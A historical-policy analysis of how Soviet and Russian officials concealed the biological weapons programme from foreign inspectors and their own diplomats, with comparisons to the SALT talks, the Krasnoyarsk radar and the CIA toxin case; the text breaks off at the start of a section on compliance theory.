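The offers that followed went well beyond the Foreign Ministry's January draft. Shevardnadze said the Americans could visit any biological facility named in their memorandum, and that their scientists could work there, starting that year if they wished. The final version also offered joint work on defence against biological weapons, which was not in the draft.

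In January Yazov had stopped an exchange of information, arguing that it would contradict earlier denials. By August the leadership was offering visits to support those denials. It changed its approach because foreigners had learned enough from Pasechnik to make a simple refusal look like an admission. Zaikov's group may have hoped that well-prepared hosts could get through a visit without revealing much. The first visits took place in January 1991, after a long negotiation, and increased Western suspicions.

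Shevardnadze delivered the denial. He mentioned the matter briefly in his memoirs, writing that Baker might have doubted his honesty because of "an unpleasant story I do not intend to tell here" and that "lying is always unproductive". He did not say when he learned the truth, but the passage is hard to read as a complaint that his colleagues had deceived him, because a deceived minister would have had good reason to tell the story.

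### Four men who "know everything"

The University of Maryland slides list only four people who "know everything" about the programme in this period: Yazov, Zaikov, Kryuchkov and Gorbachev. Shevardnadze is not on the list, but Hoffman concludes from the Katayev papers that he knew about the concealment and took an active part in discussing it.

Both can be right, because Shevardnadze did not need to know everything to know that the denial was false. Zaikov's letter would have been enough for that. According to the slides, he also had to take steps in 1990 to get more information for his dealings with Baker. He could have known that his country had broken the treaty without knowing which institutes had done what, how much material they still held or when the work would end. Even if he had wanted to make a full confession to Baker instead of lying, he perhaps did not know enough to do so.

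The list probably names the political leaders who had a recognised right to be told about the whole programme, whether or not anyone told them accurately. It can't be quite literal, because it leaves out Kalinin and the head of the 15th Directorate, who knew the daily work far better than any politician. According to the slides, the VPK presumably knew everything too. The list also includes Gorbachev, although military officials lied to him, according to the slides.

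That may explain the anger over Karpov's draft in January. The ministry sent it to 15 people, at least eleven of whom were not among the four men on the list. To Katayev and his colleague, a resolution implying that something had gone wrong in Sverdlovsk spread a secret beyond the people entitled to know it.

Shevardnadze also had more power than his officials. As a member of the Politburo until the summer of 1990, he could speak to Gorbachev directly, and by August he had enough facts to object. But he was unwilling to confront Yazov, Kryuchkov and Zaikov while he needed the military's agreement on missiles, troops in Europe and German unification. There may have been a case for putting those issues first. But as a result, he announced the policy to the Americans, though he had the best chance of anyone in the ministry of changing it.

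### What Gorbachev knew

Leitenberg writes that Politburo documents show with "absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew about the illegal offensive programme. Hoffman, more cautiously, says Gorbachev's role is unclear before Zaikov's letter of 15 May 1990, which shows that Gorbachev learned some details that day.

They differ mainly about the years before the letter. If the Politburo set a timetable in 1986 for destroying biological stocks, its leader probably knew by then that the stocks existed. But he may not have understood what Biopreparat was, or known that research was to continue after the stocks were destroyed. Officials who habitually lied to him could have described the remaining work as defence.

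Ignorance can't explain Gorbachev's denials after the letter. He discussed the subject privately with Bush at Camp David on 2 June. According to the slides, Bush kept saying that he was not sure of the facts, though this depends on whether the Soviet record and Gorbachev's own book can be trusted. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was more direct. On 8 June she told Gorbachev that Britain had information about Soviet work on biological weapons. He replied, "Apparently, we have facilities working in this field, but not quite in this direction."

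That answer was close to Biopreparat's closed legend of defensive research, because Gorbachev admitted that the facilities existed but denied their purpose. On other occasions he said that he did not know but would find out, then that his country had no such weapons, and that he had heard the Americans did. In March 1991, ten months after Zaikov's letter and two months after the first Western visits, Baker told him that the Soviet programme was colossal. When Gorbachev asked whether this might all be fantasy, Baker said the Americans didn't think so.

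It is harder to explain why Gorbachev didn't stop the work. One of his closest aides told Hoffman that the military had promised Gorbachev it would shut the programme down and never did. The long series of extensions after 1986 fits this account. So does Alibek's memoir, which recalls that in 1988 he and two General Staff colonels joked that Gorbachev's reforms were beyond the scope of simple military men. But an aide has an interest in blaming the generals, and if the account is true, Gorbachev must have known about the programme, because the military could not have promised him to close it otherwise.

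Political weakness is a better explanation for 1990 and 1991 than for the years before. Gorbachev was dealing with German unification, food shortages, demands for independence in the Baltic republics and Yeltsin's rise, and by late 1990 he had turned to the KGB and the military for support. He may have thought he could not challenge the men who ran the programme. Yet he had overruled the military on much larger matters, including the destruction of some 40,000 tanks. The Politburo had also settled for destroying the stocks and keeping the research when he still had most of his power.

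There is little to support Hoffman's further suggestion that Gorbachev may have wanted to keep biological weapons in reserve as an answer to Ronald Reagan's planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Soon after taking office Gorbachev turned down an enormous plan for a Soviet equivalent, and he could not have deterred Washington with a weapon he denied having.

Fear of exposure fits Gorbachev's behaviour better. His standing abroad depended on his reputation for openness, and admitting that the Soviet Union had broken the convention throughout his time in office would have damaged that reputation. His problem resembled the one Yazov had raised with the Foreign Ministry in January, except that by June Gorbachev was making the denials himself. None of this fully explains his choices, which Hoffman still considers a puzzle.

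Leitenberg counts as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 when British and American leaders, ministers and ambassadors pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the programme. Gorbachev promised to find out about it, but he had few people to ask, because the KGB controlled the information that reached him and the Defence Ministry ran the military institutes. The heads of the KGB and the Defence Ministry, Kryuchkov and Yazov, helped to lead the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

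## Did exposure and a presidential decree end the concealment?

Foreign inspectors first entered Biopreparat's institutes seven months before the coup of August 1991. Gorbachev had invited the Americans and the British, but the three governments spent months negotiating how many people could come, how long they could stay and which sites they would see. The institutes used the time to clean up and prepare their cover stories. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in every visit, describes what followed in *Verification Yearbook 2002* (Kelly, 2002).

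### The visits of January 1991

The team spent two weeks touring four institutes, all of which Pasechnik had known well: those at Chekhov and Obolensk, both south of Moscow; Vector, in Siberia; and his own former institute in Leningrad. A British defence intelligence officer on the team recalls in *Dr. Christopher Davis*, a Frontline interview for American public television, that Soviet officials banned video, insisted on taking any photographs themselves and used up time with long speeches.

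The inspectors wanted to know what particular rooms and machines were for. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep them out of the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers. The inspectors entered one large steel chamber, where the light didn't work. A colleague handed Davis a pocket torch, and one of the hosts seized his hand and held on for several minutes, apparently mistaking the torch for a secret sampling device. Davis asked why the inner door was covered in dents. The hosts said the door had fitted badly and the workmen had used a hammer on it. Davis thought explosive weapons tests had caused the dents.

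At Vector, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, which the Soviet Union was supposed to keep only in Moscow. Senior officials then contradicted them. Davis says his group had to wait in a room for an hour or more while their hosts made telephone calls. In Leningrad, staff said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that some milling machines were for grinding salt.

Biopreparat was using its two old cover stories on foreigners. According to Davis, officials gave a civilian explanation where they could and otherwise called the work defensive. Both stories had worked on Soviet citizens who had no other information, but the inspectors could compare them with what Pasechnik had told their governments. Compartmentalisation may also have made the stories harder to keep consistent, since a technician who knew only his own task could not tell which true remarks would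 contradict his director.

The visitors concluded that Pasechnik had been right about the four sites. They did not find what Kelly calls the "smoking gun", because they could not work through documents and the two sides disagreed about taking samples. Alibek, who had taken part on the Soviet side, confirmed after defecting that the hosts had deceived the visitors. The visits convinced two governments, but the team's reports are still classified, so everyone else has little to judge by.

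By late 1990 Soviet negotiators were also asking for visits in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team went to four American sites, three of which had belonged to the weapons programme that Nixon ended. The team saw derelict bunkers and filling lines, and claimed that the United States had kept a weapons capability in reserve. Kelly considers the demand for return visits the first step in the loss of Western confidence, because it drew attention away from Soviet conduct. But he concedes that it kept the process going and probably made it easier for Soviet directors to accept foreigners in their laboratories.

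### Yeltsin's decree and the general in charge of it

The Soviet Union dissolved that same month. Around then the Americans gave Andrei Kozyrev, the Russian foreign minister, a CIA memorandum on the programme, so the Foreign Ministry had more information than it had usually received from its own side.

Leitenberg writes that Washington forced Yeltsin to admit publicly that an offensive programme had existed and had continued until March 1992. The military officials who had run it advised him in January to continue it. Yeltsin promised the American president and the British prime minister that he would abolish the programme and dismiss these officials, but they kept their posts.

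In February Yeltsin created a committee to oversee Russia's obligations on chemical and biological weapons. He chose Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general from the weapons establishment, to lead it. There was a practical case for an insider, since few outsiders knew what needed closing. But the choice meant that a general would supervise other generals and the Foreign Ministry would not control the issue.

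The decree followed on 11 April. According to the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), under the decree Russia took over the Soviet Union's obligations under the convention, biological programmes that violated the convention were illegal, and Kuntsevich's committee would oversee compliance. *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992), an American government news report, describes a stronger decree, in which Yeltsin ordered an end to offensive research, the dismantling of production lines and the closure of test facilities. The official summary lists these separately, as steps that Russia said it had taken.

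If the official summary is accurate, the decree left somebody to decide which programmes violated the convention. The convention allows protective work, so a general who described a laboratory's work that way could keep the laboratory open without openly defying the president.

The Defence Ministry soon contradicted Yeltsin. On 22 August the American and British governments protested again, after a defector gave them more information about the Leningrad institute. Nine days later, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Russia Rejects Germ Charges*, the ministry's directorate for defence against biological weapons told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the American suspicions were "absolute lies" and that all work on such weapons had stopped in 1975. Yeltsin had conceded that the programme ran for 17 years longer.

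### What the Trilateral Statement promised

Officials of the three governments met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September 1992. Grigory Berdennikov of the Foreign Ministry led the Russian delegation, which included people from defence, health, industry and security. The meeting produced the Trilateral Statement, published on 14 September.

Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to different terms for civilian and military sites. Russia would allow visits to any non-military biological site "at any time", with unrestricted access, samples, interviews and recordings, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. After the first visits, the Americans and British would open their own comparable sites. For military sites, the three governments agreed only to set up working groups to "address" visits on a reciprocal basis.

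The agreement describes what a visit to a military facility would include, but sets no date for one and gives nobody the right to make one. This is weaker than Leitenberg's account, which says Russia committed itself to giving access to the Defence Ministry's weapons facilities. The ministry could argue about conditions for years without breaking the agreement.

American officials were hopeful all the same. One told reporters that he had left Moscow more convinced that the Russian military was "responsive to civilian direction in this matter". According to Dybvik, the official also said he was not sure that the Russians he had dealt with knew all the facts about the previous 20 years. That doubt weakens the case for his optimism, because civilian officials can't order an end to work they don't know about.

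The new arrangement was first tested in November 1992, when a Russian commission of inquiry ordered by Yeltsin met for four days to investigate the Leningrad institute. The commission consisted of senior Russian academics, and American and British observers attended. Kelly says that the observers asked the questions while the commission members watched, and that officials from Biopreparat and the health and defence ministries stayed passive. The commission concluded that nothing improper was going on at the time, but the observers thought the inquiry superficial.

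### How the talks failed

The Western teams made four more visits, to Pokrov and Berdsk in October 1993 and to Omutninsk and Obolensk in January 1994. At the first three, they found signs of weapons work done since 1975, such as large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling munitions.

The two sides disagreed about what counted as a site. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the inspectors, and Pokrov's plant had links, which the Russians denied, to a research institute. Russian officials defined a site by legal ownership, and the inspectors could enter a neighbouring building only if they gave up one of their four visits. The division into separate organisations had kept employees from seeing the whole programme, and it now kept inspectors from seeing it too.

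In February 1994 Russian teams visited two sites of the drug company Pfizer and a government animal disease laboratory in the United States. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. At one of its sites, in Indiana, they found the remains of a Second World War weapons plant. A visit the next month to Evans Medical, a British company in Liverpool, went more smoothly. The Russians suspected the company of making anthrax, but it had packaged vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. It showed them round with help from government advisers.

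The episode turned much of the American drug industry against inspections. Kelly lists this opposition among the reasons the United States rejected a verification protocol for the convention in 2001. Three years earlier, in their *Joint Statement on a Protocol to the Convention* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1998), Clinton and Yeltsin had called for the "successful conclusion" of negotiations on such a protocol.

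By the spring of 1994 the talks were mostly about procedure. At a meeting in London that April, the three sides discussed "Rules of the Road" for future visits. The rules limited each visit to two days, kept the narrow definition of a site and required both sides to agree on a visit's objectives beforehand. Russian negotiators wanted these rules and lists of definitions settled before any military site could open. They argued that the lack of rules had led to false accusations after the earlier visits. They also asked to see American military medical laboratories in other countries.

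In London, the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their former weapons programmes. The Russians gave theirs only in October, and it fell far short of what the other two had expected. The last high-level meeting, a year later, added sites from before 1975 to the list of disputes. In April 1996 Yevgeny Primakov, by then Russia's foreign minister, wrote to Warren Christopher, the American secretary of state. Christopher did not reply, and the process ended.

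Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiating teams for the failure of the talks. He argues that by 1994 the Foreign Ministry had lost control, and the Defence Ministry and the VPK were reversing everything its negotiators agreed to. He points to Oleg Ignatiev, a VPK official who had dealt with biological weapons since the early 1980s and went on to work for Yeltsin's committee. Berdennikov's complaint in January 1993 that his ministry could get nothing out of Biopreparat fits this account well.

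Kelly spreads the blame more widely. He agrees that Russia refused to account for its programme or open its military sites, but attributes the end of the talks to "a lack of collective resolve". Western leaders had other business with Moscow that seemed more likely to succeed, and the final unanswered letter came from Russia. He doesn't describe any struggle between Russian ministries, but as an inspector for the other side, he might not have seen one.

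Both men can be right about why the talks failed, since the obstacles were largely Russian and Western governments gave up trying to overcome them. Leitenberg's claim about the Foreign Ministry is harder to accept in full. It would be stronger with an example of a concession that the generals withdrew. On the most important point, they had little to withdraw, because Berdennikov's delegation did not concede a right to enter military sites in September 1992. Berdennikov may have wanted to concede it but lacked permission, or he may have thought the wording suited Russia.

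The process did change Biopreparat. Some equipment at Obolensk was gone, and Berdsk and Omutninsk had turned to other work. Kelly was unsure how much the inspections contributed, because the institutes had lost their funding and needed civilian income to survive. Many senior directors kept their jobs. The military part of the programme remained concealed, and Kelly regarded Biopreparat as only the periphery of the programme.

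### How much has Russia admitted?

Russia's official admissions are narrower than most accounts of them. Yeltsin said in 1992 that implementation of the convention "lags behind", and gave this as his reason for dropping the Soviet reservation about retaliating with biological weapons. His wording could refer to a breach of the convention or just to slow paperwork.

The Trilateral Statement is worded with similar care. In it Russia "confirmed the termination of offensive research" and the dismantling of "experimental" production lines. The convention doesn't ban research, and the statement contains no admission that the Soviet Union had broken it, though readers naturally infer that it had. The plainest admission comes second-hand from the American spokesman, Richard Boucher, who said that Russian officials had confirmed during the meeting that an illegal programme existed.

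Russia could have set out the facts in 1992, when it submitted its first declaration about past programmes under the confidence-building measures. Instead, it described Biopreparat as an organisation that made medicines and "other protective preparations" and lacked the infrastructure to produce biological weapons agents. This description repeated the open legend and added a little of the closed one.

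The government also went back to its old account of Sverdlovsk. Yeltsin had blamed the military in an interview, but in March 1997 a Russian delegation told a meeting of the convention's parties in Geneva that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. A delegation's prepared statement carries more official weight than an interview, even a president's. Komplektov had read out the same explanation in 1980, but by 1997 scientists had published the evidence against it.

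Few people noticed the changes in Russia's criminal law on biological weapons. In 1993 Russia made work on these weapons a crime, as Shevardnadze had told Baker it might. In 1996 it removed the offence, which had covered developing and keeping them. In 2003, under Putin, it restored part of the ban, but apparently not the part on keeping the weapons. Russia declared none of these changes under the convention, although Article IV requires a domestic ban.

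Careless drafting could explain the change of 1996, but a debate in the Russian parliament in 2001 suggests another reason. Valery Vorotnikov, the deputy presenting a legal reform, said that the words "biological weapon" had to be removed because the Soviet Union had fulfilled all its obligations in 1975, so Russia could have no such weapons to guard. He may well have believed the false declaration of June 1975, which by then was being used as a basis for writing laws.

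### Russia as accuser

The Russian government now denies the Soviet programme and accuses other countries of breaking the convention. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, it called a formal meeting of the parties under Article V over American-funded laboratories there. Most of the states taking part rejected its claims. Russia then lodged the first Article VI complaint with the Security Council, along with a draft resolution to have the Council's members investigate. The Trench's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* records two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions on 2 November.

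The UN disarmament office told the Council that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Moscow replied that the office relied only on Ukraine's own declarations and could not verify them. That fairly describes how the confidence-building measures work, and the office cannot verify Russia's declarations either.

The accusations continued in June 2026, when Russian state media reported General Alexey Rtishchev's claim that newly published American documents support them (Sputnik, *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine*, 2026). Rtishchev, who heads Russia's radiation, chemical and biological protection forces, argues that the germs in Ukrainian collections don't match the country's present health problems. This is weak evidence of weapons work, because public health laboratories also keep organisms that cause rare diseases.

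Russian diplomats make the same case abroad. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, complained that the United States and Ukraine had not answered Russia's questions about biological laboratories, according to Kommersant's *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий*. In May 2026 Russia's ambassador in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* treats Germany's failure to submit its yearly declaration as grounds for suspicion, but warns that without verification the convention is turning into "an arena for political accusations". SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, calls the Russian claims a disinformation campaign.

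As in Burgasov's time, a general provides the technical claims and diplomats present them to other governments. None of this shows whether today's diplomats believe the claims.

The American position has changed more than once. The US compliance report of 2005 charged that Russia "continues to maintain" an offensive programme, according to Arms Control Today (2005). Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* complained that the 2012 edition called it "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations. The State Department (2025) returned to a definite finding in its April report, which assesses that Russia has an active offensive programme and that the Soviet one was "absorbed, not dismantled".

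The public version of the 2025 report contains little evidence that an outsider could check. It cites expensive renovations in 2024 at the military institute in Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk), and yearly declarations in which Russia reports "nothing new to declare" about its biological defence research. The renovations could also be for defensive work. The report also says that Russia has never revealed any of its Defence Ministry sites in these declarations. This may be true of Russia since 1991, but the Soviet Union acknowledged the Sverdlovsk laboratory in the 1980s. Washington and Moscow held no talks on the subject in 2024.

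In October 2026 a 28-year-old worker at the anti-plague institute in Irkutsk died of pneumonia. The institute is a public health laboratory, not one of the military sites. Russian officials ruled out pneumonic plague but had not named the cause nearly two weeks later, according to Callaway's *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery*. Outlook India's *Why a Suspected Plague Case at Russia’s Irkutsk Anti-Plague Institute Raised Bioweapons* points out that even an accident with plague would not prove weapons work, and cites the April 2025 report as the American view.

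The three military institutes would be the places to look for such proof. They are still closed to foreign inspectors, and the working groups that were supposed to arrange visits stopped meeting in the 1990s.

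## Have treaty officials been left uninformed in other cases?

Military and intelligence bodies have kept treaty officials uninformed about other subjects, in both Washington and Moscow. Soviet diplomats negotiated limits on missiles without understanding what their own generals wanted. The American ambassador who negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention did not know that the CIA was keeping toxins the president had ordered destroyed.

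### The missile talks

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Vladimir Semyonov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet delegation, which also included senior military officers. One of them, General Nikolai Ogarkov, reportedly took an American delegate aside and asked him not to discuss details of Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians, because those details were the military's business.

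The story comes from the American side, and it doesn't show how much the civilians knew. Ogarkov may only have been enforcing a secrecy rule that everyone in the delegation understood. But former Soviet officials later described something similar. In a transcript at the National Security Archive, one of them recalls that "none of the Russian diplomats including top ambassadors" knew Soviet military doctrine, and that they knew only the official line that the country was always on the defensive.

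In another excerpt from the National Security Archive, a former ambassador reminisces with "Cy" and "Zbig", evidently Cyrus Vance and Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's secretary of state and national security adviser. The speaker is probably Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington. He says he was sometimes able to speak to a minister on the military side, but only because he happened to know him. Moscow might instruct him not to compromise on an issue, or merely to inform the Americans of the Soviet position, without telling him what it really wanted. Sometimes it asked him to find things out from the Americans.

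An ambassador in this position could deliver a proposal but could hardly judge which concessions mattered to his own side. He was still better off than a colleague defending the biological convention, because he knew that the missiles existed, and American satellites could count the launchers. Secrecy made him a less effective negotiator, but he did not have to deny that his country had the weapons under discussion.

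Soviet civilians couldn't learn much about Soviet weapons from the press either. Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT* describes 220 foreign correspondents arriving in Helsinki, but the Americans accepted a Soviet proposal to ban announcements and background briefings. That left the American delegation as the civilians' best available source, which apparently worried Ogarkov.

Soviet diplomats could achieve more when they had information from abroad. Roland Timerbaev, a Foreign Ministry official, recalls in his memoirs that his department collected American suggestions, made from 1964 onwards, that both countries give up building missile defences. Late in 1965 or early in 1966, Gromyko signed a proposal that the Soviet agencies study the idea. A senior scientist at the VPK then called Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked him sarcastically how anyone could forbid defence. In March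 1966 Moscow nonetheless told Dobrynin to explore an agreement, and in 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

### How the Foreign Ministry won a veto

The ministry also gained a formal say over nuclear exports after other officials had bypassed it. In the second half of the 1970s, a Libyan delegation offered Moscow 10 billion dollars for nuclear facilities that, in Timerbaev's view, amounted to a military programme. Soviet negotiators agreed a memorandum of intent without the consent of the ministry's leaders.

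Several days later a note to the Politburo arrived for Gromyko to sign. The defence minister, the head of the KGB and the chairman of the VPK had already signed it. Georgy Korniyenko, the deputy minister whom the American ambassador would question about Sverdlovsk in 1980, advised Gromyko to sign but to add a few words of doubt about the spread of nuclear weapons. Korniyenko then sent Timerbaev to the planning meetings, and Timerbaev understood that his job was to obstruct the project. The project came to nothing, probably because Libya ran short of money.

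Afterwards the ministry persuaded the Politburo to set up an interagency commission under Korniyenko, which had to approve in advance any international dealings that could help spread nuclear weapons. A government decree of January 1982 required the Foreign Ministry's agreement to every nuclear export.

Timerbaev was proud of this work, and his account favours his own ministry. But it shows that Soviet diplomats could win a veto and use it. Two conditions helped them. The Libyan plan needed Gromyko's signature, so it could not stay hidden from him for more than a few days, and the Defence Ministry usually agreed with the diplomats about nuclear proliferation. Neither condition applied to Biopreparat. And because the commission dealt with Soviet actions abroad, it gave the Foreign Ministry no right to ask about laboratories at home.

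### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty allowed each country to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory and facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help to guide a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. In 1983 American satellites detected a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The legal argument was therefore about the radar's purpose, as it would have been for a biological laboratory.

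On 23 October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Supreme Soviet, the national parliament, that the radar broke the treaty. He compared its size to an Egyptian pyramid's and said the leadership had dealt with the matter for four years and had needed time to learn the whole truth. Those four years began in 1985, when he became foreign minister.

His account is hard to accept in full. The Americans had been complaining about the radar for two years before he took office, and a map and the text of the treaty were enough to show that an early-warning radar was not allowed at that location. He may have lacked proof that the explanation about space tracking was false, and the Defence Ministry could have withheld that proof from him for a long time.

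Former Soviet officials have since said that the planners knew the site conflicted with the treaty and chose it because building in the far north would have cost much more. If so, the leaders who approved the radar were not deceived about it. But Brezhnev and his defence minister, Ustinov, were dead by the time Shevardnadze became foreign minister, and the people who knew had little reason to volunteer the facts to a newcomer from outside the arms control system. His claim may be true of himself but misleading about "the leadership".

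He also had something to gain from blaming his predecessors. Documents at the National Security Archive show that he knew the biological programme was being concealed, so his openness about the radar doesn't guarantee that he was honest about when he learned of it.

The radar embarrassed Soviet diplomats because they were demanding strict observance of the same treaty. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021), by the former chief Soviet negotiator, recounts the dispute over Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. Washington claimed that the ABM Treaty allowed tests there. Moscow insisted on the treaty as signed in 1972, and for years it refused to agree to cuts in offensive missiles unless both countries promised not to withdraw from it.

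Yuri Nazarkin thought this last demand awkward and told Shevardnadze so in February 1986. The minister listened and took notes but said nothing. Decades later, Nazarkin still did not know who had thought of it, though he suspected the military and the weapons industry. Shevardnadze dropped the demand in September 1989, at a meeting with Baker in Wyoming, where he also promised to dismantle the radar.

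After the admission in parliament, Nazarkin no longer had to defend the radar. Two months later, that December, he accompanied eight Soviet scientists to two American missile defence laboratories and repeated at every stop, "in a robotic fashion", that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was sacred to Moscow.

The violation was much easier to discover than Biopreparat because satellites could photograph the radar. American members of Congress toured the unfinished building in 1987. A foreign minister who wanted to end the dispute could order the radar's demolition, and outsiders could see it done. Shevardnadze would have had no comparable way to prove that the Soviet Union had given up biological weapons, even if he had persuaded the military to do so.

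### The American deception

American officials were also left uninformed, in one case about a deception operation rather than a weapons programme. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. Leitenberg writes that after Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive programme.

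The CIA and the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, learned of this only in early 1971. By the middle of that year the government had stopped the messages. The council's staff had particular reason to be angry, because for more than a year after Nixon's decision another part of the government had been telling Moscow that it was a fraud. According to the National Security Archive, the staff had spent the summer and autumn of 1969 on the review that led to the decision.

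The American delegation in Geneva began negotiating the convention with the Soviet side in the spring of 1971, as the deception was ending. Unless somebody in Washington had warned them, its members were citing Nixon's renunciation without knowing that a source Moscow trusted had said the renunciation was false.

Historians disagree about whether the messages did any harm. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, identifies one of the channels as Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence secretly working for the Americans. He thinks the false reports may have influenced Moscow. The Soviet leadership stepped up its biological work in January 1973, but that was about 18 months after the messages stopped, so the timing only loosely supports his view.

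Leitenberg believes the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. He bases this on interviews with former officials from the Politburo's staff and the Foreign Ministry, and with senior scientists from the weapons programme. He adds that the deception never appears in the Central Committee documents and that Soviet intelligence never found a place where the supposed American programme could have been.

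These arguments are weaker than his firm conclusion suggests. The documents begin in 1986, and he acknowledges that they do not help answer the question. Soviet intelligence might have believed a report in 1970 even if it later failed to find the laboratory. The Foreign Ministry had no recognised role in the Soviet decision of 1971, so its former officials were poorly placed to know what had persuaded the generals. The false messages also arrived during much of the period when that decision was probably being formed.

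Still, Leitenberg is probably right that Moscow would have expanded the programme anyway, because Soviet scientists and military biologists had their own reasons to want it. Garthoff's suggestion is more plausible in a limited form. General Smirnov had to persuade sceptical colleagues that biological weapons were worth having, and a secret report that the Americans still thought they were would have helped him.

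### The toxin in the CIA's storeroom

The CIA case is much better documented, because Senator Frank Church's committee on the intelligence agencies questioned the people involved under oath in September 1975. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976) contains the hearings.

Nixon's first order did not clearly cover toxins, the poisons that living things produce, so in February 1970 he extended it to them. Under an arrangement dating from 1952, a unit at the Army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, kept small stocks for the CIA. Only two or three CIA officers were cleared for the project at any one time, and they put little in writing.

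That February Nathan Gordon, head of the CIA's chemistry branch, dictated a memorandum with a plan to keep the stock at a private site. His superiors apparently never received it. Instead, about 11 grams of shellfish toxin went from Fort Detrick to a CIA storeroom in Washington. The branch chief at the time, evidently Gordon, later told investigators that destroying the toxin made no sense because it had been so difficult and expensive to obtain. An inventory from about the time of the move did not list the toxin.

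Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, and his deputy for covert operations testified that they had given oral orders to destroy the agency's stock. Gordon told the Church Committee that he had never heard of such an order from either man. Nothing had been put in writing, so the senators could not establish who was right. In January 1973 a committee of the National Security Council reported to Nixon that the programmes for disposing of biological stocks were "virtually complete". The committee probably believed this, since nobody had asked the CIA for an inventory.

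James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention in 1971, was also unaware. He testified that the possibility of the CIA having such materials was not "something that we even thought about". He said the United States had accepted the treaty knowing that it could not verify what other countries were doing, and it now turned out that "we could not know about our own situation".

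His position was less serious than that of the Soviet diplomats who dealt with Sverdlovsk. No foreign government had asked him about the CIA, so he had not issued a false denial. The quantity of toxin was tiny, and Nixon had really meant to give up the weapons. The CIA had disobeyed him for five years, but the United States had probably not yet broken the convention, because the CIA found the toxin on 20 May 1975, within the nine months that the treaty allowed for destroying stocks.

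The CIA found the toxin because William Colby, by then its director, had repeatedly ordered staff to report questionable past activities. In late April an officer mentioned the work at Fort Detrick, and a search found the bottles in a little-used vault. The agency told the White House and the chairmen of its congressional oversight committees, and informed Church's committee in mid-June. Senate leaders had already warned the agency not to destroy anything during the investigation, so it needed the committee's permission to destroy the toxin as Nixon had ordered.

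Helms called the episode "an aberration", a remark also quoted in Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*. He denied that compartmentalisation was to blame and suggested that "human communication" might have been. He had a point, because Nixon's order was public and Helms could have sent it to his staff in writing. But so few people were cleared for the project that hardly anyone could have noticed that the toxin was missing from the inventory. Helms himself said it was hard to look for something you didn't expect to find.

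Leonard said the president's order should have gone in writing, unclassified, to the people who knew what was in the laboratories. They should then have certified that they had read it and that, as far as they knew, everyone in their office was complying. He had heard that the Defense Department did something similar for the ABM Treaty.

The certificates that American department heads signed in January 1976 were close to what Leonard wanted, but he also wanted assurances from the middle levels of government. If Helms had signed a certificate in 1970, he would have believed it was true, but it would have been false.

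### Did open institutions make the difference?

American institutions were better at exposing a secret they had heard of than at discovering one. The Senate could make Helms and Gordon testify in public, where they contradicted each other, and no Soviet body could have done the same to Yazov or Kalinin. But the senators learned about the toxin only after someone inside the CIA spoke up, and the deception operation stayed out of public view for much longer.

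| | SALT | Krasnoyarsk radar | American deception | CIA toxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who lacked the facts | Soviet diplomats, including ambassadors | Shevardnadze, by his own account | The National Security Council and the CIA | The president, the CIA's director and the treaty's American negotiator |
| Who had them | The Soviet military | The military and the weapons industry | The FBI and the Army | A few CIA officers and Army scientists |
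| For how long | Throughout the talks of the 1970s | Up to four years, by his account | More than a year after Nixon's renunciation | Five years |
| How they came out | American negotiators; later recollections | American satellites, then a Soviet admission | Discovery inside the government in 1971; Garthoff's article in 2000 | A CIA officer's report and a search |
| Legislature | No known part | Members of Congress visited; Shevardnadze confessed to the Supreme Soviet | No known part | Public hearings with sworn witnesses |
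| Courts | No known part | No known part | No known part | No known part |
| Press | Shut out by a news ban | Reported American accusations for years | No known part in stopping it | Reported the hearings |

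## Does the case refute the idea that officials carry treaty norms into government?

Many scholars of international law expect officials who work on a treaty to carry its rules into their own governments. The Soviet case refutes a strong version of this idea, that years of negotiating and defending a treaty gradually lead a state to comply with it. The case does not refute a weaker version, that officials can help make a state comply if they know what the state is doing and have some standing to object. But anyone defending even the weaker version has to explain why, in 1990, some Soviet diplomats knew that their government was lying about biological weapons and still could not change its policy.

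Compliance scholars appear to have written little about Biopreparat. Their best-known works deal with human rights, trade, pollution and missiles, so applying them to a secret biological programme requires some inference.

### What the theory claims

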